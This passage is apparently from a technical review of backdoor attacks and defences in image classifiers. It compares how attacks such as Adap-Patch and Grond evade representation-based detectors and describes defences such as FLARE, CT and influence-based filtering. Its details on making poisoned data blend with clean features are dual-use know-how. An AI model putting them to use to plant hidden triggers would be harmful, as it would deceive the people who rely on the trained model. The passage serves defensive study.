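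A backdoor that rarely works will leave few traces. Adap-Patch succeeded only 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, and its success on the other datasets ranged from almost nothing to 67%. Its average feature footprint of 0.23 therefore comes mostly from models in which the attack largely failed.

Adap-Patch did work in one setting, CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, where it succeeded 92.2% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues retrained that model 14 times, and in all 15 versions triggered and clean images formed less distinct clusters than in any of 28 models with other attacks. However, the distances measured in the Adap-Patch models overlapped with those in the other 28. The first version had a distance of 1.91, compared with 2.01 for a BadNets model with a 5% poisoning rate.

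So the same successful backdoor looks hidden by one measure and fairly ordinary by another. The cluster score comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can show overlap that isn't there, whereas the distance compares the groups along directions that matter to the last layer.

Oddly, Adap-Patch worked better with less poison. Perhaps a higher rate also adds more trigger images with correct labels, which teach the network to ignore the trigger. But Xu, Liu and colleagues had reported 100% success for Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 at the same 5% rate, and 99.7% for Adap-Blend, where the later study found 53.9%. Both studies used the same network design. Either the implementations or the settings must differ in a way that greatly changes the attack, so the neuron measurements from one study may not describe the backdoors in the other.

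The two studies also share two authors, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek. The reviewers who accepted the later study credited it with independently confirming earlier results. This somewhat overstates its independence, because some of the people who found that Grond has the smallest parameter footprint also designed Grond.

Grond's unusually low Lipschitz constants might help defenders detect it. In 15 versions on CIFAR-10, its highest Lipschitz constant stayed between 3.44 and 4.60, compared with 6.09 for the clean model. A defender who looks only for high constants will miss Grond, but one who checks for outliers in both directions might notice it. Tajalli and colleagues don't propose such a check, and it could well also flag a clean model trained with strong regularisation.

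Tajalli and colleagues report no parameter measurements for transformers, because both neuron measures are defined for convolutional channels. For VGG16, the other convolutional network in the study, they report them for only three attacks, which don't include Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend. Everything known about the neuron footprints of these two attacks therefore comes from one architecture, ResNet-18. The parameter measurements also leave out the latent-distance attacks.

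Feature footprints may not carry over to transformers either. The ranking of attacks by feature footprint was similar for ResNet-18 and VGG16, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, the correlation was 0.35, partly because several attacks hardly worked on the transformer.

### Separation in other layers

Most of these measurements are taken at the last hidden layer, which is also where most attacks are designed to hide the backdoor. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, examined the whole network and found a backdoor whose poisoned inputs have activations that blend with those of clean inputs in the late layers but not in earlier ones.

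The clearest case is an all-to-all version of BadNets, where the trigger makes the network label each class as the next one. For example, it labels a triggered aeroplane as a car and a triggered car as a bird. The network has to recognise both the trigger and the object to do this, so the backdoor depends on clean features even without an added penalty to enforce it.

This dependence weakened several signs that detectors rely on. In the first ten passes over the data, the network learned the all-to-all backdoor more slowly than the clean task, whereas it learned the ordinary version almost at once. The object replaced the trigger as the part of the image that most influenced the network's answer. When Hou and colleagues perturbed the images or the weights, predictions for triggered images changed about as much as those for clean ones.

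The hidden layers still revealed the backdoor. In two-dimensional plots, triggered and clean images formed separate groups in shallow and middle layers, such as the sixth and tenth, and the separation faded in deeper layers. These plots are better evidence than usual because they show separation rather than overlap.

A plausible reason is that early layers respond to local patterns, such as a sticker. Gu and colleagues had found filters for the trigger in the first layer of a digit recogniser. Later layers discard such details and keep the features that decide the class, so the representation of a triggered aeroplane has to resemble that of a car. If so, a trigger without a distinct local pattern could escape detection. An all-to-all version of WaNet, which warps the image slightly, showed no clear separation in most layers.

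FLARE, the method that Hou and colleagues built on this, filters a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and runs every training image through it. For each channel, she takes the activation a that is least likely under a normal distribution,

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's usual mean and variance, which the network already stores for its own normalisation. (The published formula leaves out the square, but without it the method would miss unusually low activations.) The smallest p in each channel, collected from all layers, describes the image.

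The defender then compresses these descriptions and splits the images into two clusters. Deep layers separate clean images by class and create many small clusters, so FLARE drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster no longer breaks apart. It finally marks as poisoned the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of density thresholds, since images that share a trigger should be packed more tightly.

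Hou and colleagues report that this works against 22 attacks, including all-to-all ones. It doesn't directly help someone who receives a finished model from an attacker who controlled training, because the recipient has no poisoned training set to cluster. The recipient could still compare the activations of incoming images with those of clean images in every layer. An attacker could respond by penalising differences in several layers, as DEFEAT and the entangled watermarks already do. It is an open question whether that would work in the earliest layers, where representations are still close to the pixels.

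### Finding the poison by how the model learns

Another defence, CT, doesn't use representations and has done well against Adap-Patch. It trains a model on the suspect data together with batches of randomly labelled clean images. The random labels stop the model from predicting the classes of ordinary objects, but they don't disrupt the link between the trigger and the target class, because none of the clean images contains the trigger. If the model still predicts the label an image has in the suspect data, the image is probably poisoned.

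Xu, Liu and colleagues tested CT on CIFAR-10. It found every image poisoned by BadNets at every poisoning rate. With Adap-Patch, it found between 72% and 99% of the poisoned images at rates from 1% to 5%, and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of clean images. SPECTRE, which searches the representations, found none of Adap-Patch's poisoned images in Qi and colleagues' own tests.

CT became much less useful when few images were poisoned. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, it found 86 of Adap-Patch's 150 poisoned images but also flagged 3,825 clean ones, so only about one in 45 flagged images was poisoned.

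CT should struggle when the trigger consists of the target class's own features, because the random labels would then disrupt the backdoor along with the clean task. Adap-Patch's poisoned images are mixed with clean images in the representation, but CT still detects them because the trigger is a foreign pattern.

### When the trigger is a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

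They support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The resulting images look plausible, yet adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". In the second, they changed nothing in the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", so the ball acted as a trigger even though no attacker had planted one.

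A detector that flags the hats needs a criterion that doesn't also flag every other feature that happens to be common in one class. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rest on some assumption, which attackers can try to violate. Clustering defences rely on triggered and clean inputs separating, which Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend were designed to prevent. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and a hat isn't especially small.

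Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature after training on k other images that have it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more example. A successful backdoor must be strong at some point, because the trigger does nothing when k is zero and works well when k is large. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to prefer the weaker one.

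To estimate strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 models per test, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, and calculated how much each training image affected the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data, or a fifth in one case. After retraining, accuracy in assigning triggered images their correct labels was within one point of accuracy on clean images in all eight tests. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, at least partly because there was less data to train on.

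In one test, the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the images poisoned and each model trained on half the data, every model already had so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was about zero. Training each model on 30% of the data solved the problem. An attacker might cause a similar failure on purpose. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch include trigger images with correct labels, which should reduce the effect of each additional poisoned example, but Khaddaj and colleagues tested only simpler attacks.

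Their argument applies to a defender who has only the suspect training set. It doesn't rule out detection by someone who also has trusted data, although using such data is itself an assumption about what clean images look like. In a trusted collection, dogs wear hats about as often as cats do, so a model that answers "cat" whenever it sees a hat is visibly wrong. Trusted data wouldn't expose a tennis ball trigger in the same way, because the clean task depends on the link between the ball and its class.

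The argument also concerns finding a backdoor, not removing it. Fine-tuning on trusted images can weaken the link between hats and cats even if the defender never suspects hats. A test by Xu, Liu and colleagues gives this some support. They used a small picture of a car as the trigger in four models, two of which had "car" as the target class, and trained all four to leave weak neuron traces. CLP barely affected the backdoors, leaving attack success between 71% and 100%. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, cut attack success to between 7% and 31% and lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points.
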